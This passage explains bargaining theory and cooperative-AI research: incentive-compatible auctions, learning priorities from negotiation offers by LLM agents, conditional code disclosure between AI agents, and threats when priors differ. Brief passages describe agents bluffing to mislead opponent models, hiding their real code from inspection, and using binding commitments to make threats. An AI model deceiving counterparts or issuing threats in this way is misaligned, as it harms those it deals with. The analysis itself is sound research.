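Low-cost signals were no more credible than costless ones, except when the cost was reducible. One of Quek's real-world examples of a reducible cost is building shelters for civilians, which is expensive at first but makes a later war less costly. A reducible cost therefore both reveals what an agent wants and changes what it will do.

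The table is more reliable for comparing ratings within a row than between rows. The costless signal was the same in all four experiments, yet its rating ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording alone must have affected people's answers. The participants also had nothing at stake. In an earlier study using a signalling game, Quek found that sinking costs was informative, because players with more resolve were more likely to do it, but their opponents were no more likely to give way when they did.

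### Rules that make honesty pay

Sometimes a third party can set rules under which lying doesn't help. In a second-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose Ann would pay 10 coins for the last seat on a coach and Ben would pay 40. If both bid honestly, Ben wins and pays 10. Bidding less wouldn't lower his price, and bidding below 10 would lose him the seat. Bidding more than 40 would change the outcome only if someone else had also bid more than 40, and then he would pay more than the seat is worth to him. So Ben does best by bidding honestly, whatever he expects Ann to bid.

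Economists call such a rule incentive compatible, meaning that no agent gains by reporting a false value. The auction needs an organiser the bidders trust to follow the rule, bidders who don't collude, and losers who accept the result instead of fighting. It measures value only in coins, so Ann may have bid less than Ben just because she has less money.

Honesty is harder to secure when both sides of a trade have private values. Suppose a buyer values a painting at 60 and its owner values it at 40. The buyer will be honest if it pays whatever value the owner reports, and the owner will be honest if it receives whatever value the buyer reports. But then the buyer pays 40, the owner receives 60, and someone else has to supply the missing 20. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under broad conditions, no voluntary rule can both reward honesty and bring about every worthwhile trade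 without an outside subsidy. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, take this result as a reason to look for ways agents could prove their private information instead of just reporting it.

The fight over the prize is easier to resolve, because each side's payoff from fighting is 50 minus a cost, so both prefer an even split however keen they are. A rule that always splits the prize according to the odds needs no reports about value, though both sides must agree on the odds. The proposer is hard to persuade to accept this rule, because the proposer can keep 60 for certain by offering 40, and more on average if the responder is probably less keen.

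### Learning priorities from offers

When a bargain covers several issues, each side's offers are evidence of which ones it cares about. Negotiating programs commonly assume that the value of a deal is a weighted sum over the issues, and that an opponent starts by demanding nearly everything and gradually settles for less.

Suppose a supplier is negotiating over price and delivery date. Either price has a weight of 0.7 and the date 0.3, or the reverse, and the two possibilities are equally likely. The supplier offers to give way halfway on the date but not at all on the price. If price matters more, this deal is worth 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85 to the supplier. If the date matters more, it is worth 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65. Say the program expects the supplier to be aiming for about 0.8 at this stage. The likelihood of the offer is proportional to

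exp(−(value of the deal − expected value)² / 2σ²),

where σ is the typical gap between the two. With σ at 0.1, the offer raises the probability that price matters more from 0.50 to 0.73.

*Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) also uses what the negotiators say. A language model turns each message into a simple statement, such as "price is important", and the program sets the probability that an agent says this to the issue's share of the total weight. The supplier would say it with a probability of 0.7 if price matters more and 0.3 if the date does, so hearing it raises the probability that price matters more from 0.73 to 0.86.

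The method was tested on a simulated dispute over a sports facility, in which six parties, all played by GPT-4.1, negotiated over five issues for 24 rounds. Of the 720 possible deals, only three were acceptable to everyone, and 21 were acceptable to at least five parties, including the two that could veto a deal. The table gives results from 500 negotiations for each method.

| Who estimated the others' preferences | All six agreed | At least five agreed |
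|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 37% | 76% |
| The leader, from offers | 45% | 82% |
| The leader, from offers and messages | 46% | 78% |
| Everyone, from offers | 56% | 92% |
| Everyone, from offers and messages | 62% | 89% |
| Everyone, by asking the language model to guess | 32% | 69% |

Most of the improvement came from using offers. Adding messages raised full agreement by 6 points and lowered the looser kind by 3, but with 500 negotiations each, differences of that size are close to what chance could produce. Messages also made the estimates slightly more accurate, reducing the typical error in estimating the score a party gave an option from about 13.7 points to 12.6.

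These methods fail when opponents don't behave as expected. Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues list common assumptions in *Measuring the Performance of Online Opponent Models in Automated Bilateral Negotiation*, including that an agent's first offer is its favourite deal and that it offers its preferred options more often. But one competition agent they describe makes its first offer at random. The top three agents in both the 2010 and 2011 international negotiation competitions didn't model their opponents, yet beat agents that did. A poor model can lead an agent to keep proposing deals that the opponent dislikes, and building any model takes time that the agent could spend exploring other deals. Designers still use these methods. For example, the competition agent *ChargingBoul* (2025) estimates preferences from how often an opponent offers each option.

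An opponent that knows about the model can also mislead it, much as an agent can take a deceptive path. The supplier could insist on a late delivery date that it doesn't need, then give it up for a higher price. Konishi and colleagues assume that messages are broadly truthful and leave bluffing to future work.

They also leave out the lowest offer a party would accept, which is the number that matters most in dividing the prize. Knowing that the supplier cares more about price than about the date helps the other side find a good exchange, but it doesn't show the lowest price the supplier would accept. When the parties have only one prize to divide, they have no priorities among issues to learn about.

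### Disclosure and its risks

A computer program may be able to show another agent how it works inside, which a person cannot do. If agents can prove their private information, they often will. Responders with the lowest fighting costs would prove them to get better offers. The proposer would then assume that anyone who stayed silent had a higher cost, so responders with slightly higher costs would prove theirs too. This process, which economists call unravelling, would continue until only the responders with the highest costs had nothing to gain from proving them.

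It can stop if the proof also reveals something dangerous. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, a country could let in inspectors to prove that its army is strong, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point. The same can happen in the fight over the prize. Suppose the responder has a weak point in one of two places. A surprise attack on the right place gains the proposer 10 and costs the responder 15, and an attack on the wrong place costs the proposer 20. A proposer that has to guess would lose 5 on average, so it doesn't attack. If the keen responder let inspectors in, it would receive an offer of 40 but then lose 15 in the attack, so it does better by keeping them out and fighting.

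DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. Each agent submits a device, such as a program, that reads the other agent's device before acting. The responder's device reveals the responder's private information only if the proposer's device is bound to keep to an agreed deal, which here includes not attacking the weak point. Suppose the deal gives a keen responder 45 and a less keen one 20, and a responder that refuses to disclose is offered 10. With q at 60%, everyone does better than before.

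| | Without disclosure | With conditional disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Keen responder | 40 | 45 |
| Less keen responder | 10 | 20 |
| Proposer, on average | 66 | 70 |

The less keen responder can't claim the 45, because its device has to prove what it reveals. The deal therefore doesn't have to be incentive compatible, which removes the obstacle that Myerson and Satterthwaite identified. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents with such devices can reach any efficient outcome in equilibrium, as long as each agent gets at least the payoff that the others could hold it down to. But the agents still have to choose among the many outcomes that meet this condition, and a keen responder would rather have 60 than 45.

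The simplest device cooperates only with particular devices that it recognises, so it would not cooperate with an equally trustworthy program written differently. DiGiovanni and Clifton's more flexible program runs the other program to see what it would do. If the other program does the same, the two could wait for each other forever. To prevent this, each has a small probability ε of cooperating without checking, and a shared random signal makes them do this at the same time. Cheating therefore occasionally goes unpunished. If ε is 1% and the highest possible payoff is 100, an agent can gain at most about 2 on average by cheating.

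### Checking that the disclosed code is the code that runs

All this depends on the disclosed program controlling the agent. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, describes two robots that read each other's code and then each press a button. Even if the code selects "cooperate", neither robot can tell from reading it whether the other will press that button. Clifton calls this a credibility gap and suggests that zero-knowledge proofs, which prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might help to close it.

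Sharing code can also reveal secrets that an agent wanted to disclose only under certain conditions. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for an agent's strategy separate from its private information. Alternatively, both agents could place copies of themselves in a sealed computer, where the copies inspect each other and report only what their devices have agreed to reveal. If a copy tries to send out anything more, the computer deletes its contents. Each agent would have to trust the computer and know that the copy inside matched the agent outside.

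Neural networks make this harder because their commitments may be spread across a vast number of parameters instead of written in readable code. DiGiovanni and Clifton noted in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the transparency their method needs. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, adds that some agents may be too complex to summarise. An observer might have to run expensive simulations of them to learn how willing they are to fight, and might still be unsure whether it had been given the real agent to simulate.

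Clifton warns that partial progress could also increase the total losses from conflict. If agents become better at making binding commitments before they become better at revealing what they know, some may use those commitments to make threats.

### When agents start from different priors

In the fight over the prize, the proposer's best offer depended on whether it put q above or below 50%. Game theorists usually assume that all agents share a prior and know that they share it, and DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem makes the same assumption. Clifton doubts that this is realistic, particularly for priors about the costs of conflict. Informative enough observations would bring different priors together, but watching an agent often reveals little about how much it values its goal. The prior selection problem is that two sensible agents may therefore keep different priors, and each may also be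 wrong about the other's.

Such a disagreement can be disastrous when one side makes a threat. In one of Clifton's examples, a target that gives in to a threat loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. Some threateners can bind themselves to carry out a threat, while others can only bluff. The target should give in if it is more than 50% sure that the threatener has bound itself, because it would then lose more than 5 on average by refusing.

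Suppose the target is 30% sure that the threat is binding, but the threatener thinks the target is 70% sure. The threatener expects the target to give in, so it binds itself and makes the threat. The target thinks it is probably a bluff and refuses. The threatener then has to carry out the threat, which is the worst outcome for both. If they had known that they shared a prior of 70%, the target would have given in, and with a known shared prior of 30%, the threatener would not have made a binding threat. The threat is carried out even though each agent acted sensibly given its beliefs and knew exactly what the other wanted.

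They can't solve this by reporting their probabilities and averaging them. The target would overstate its confidence that the threatener is bluffing, for the same reason that a less keen responder claims to be keen. They could instead let a trusted third party estimate the probability that the threatener isn't bluffing, or agree on a formula based on evidence both can see. But a higher estimate favours the threatener over the target, so they would also have to bargain over the choice of third party or formula. That bargain should be easiest to strike before either agent knows which of them will make the threats.
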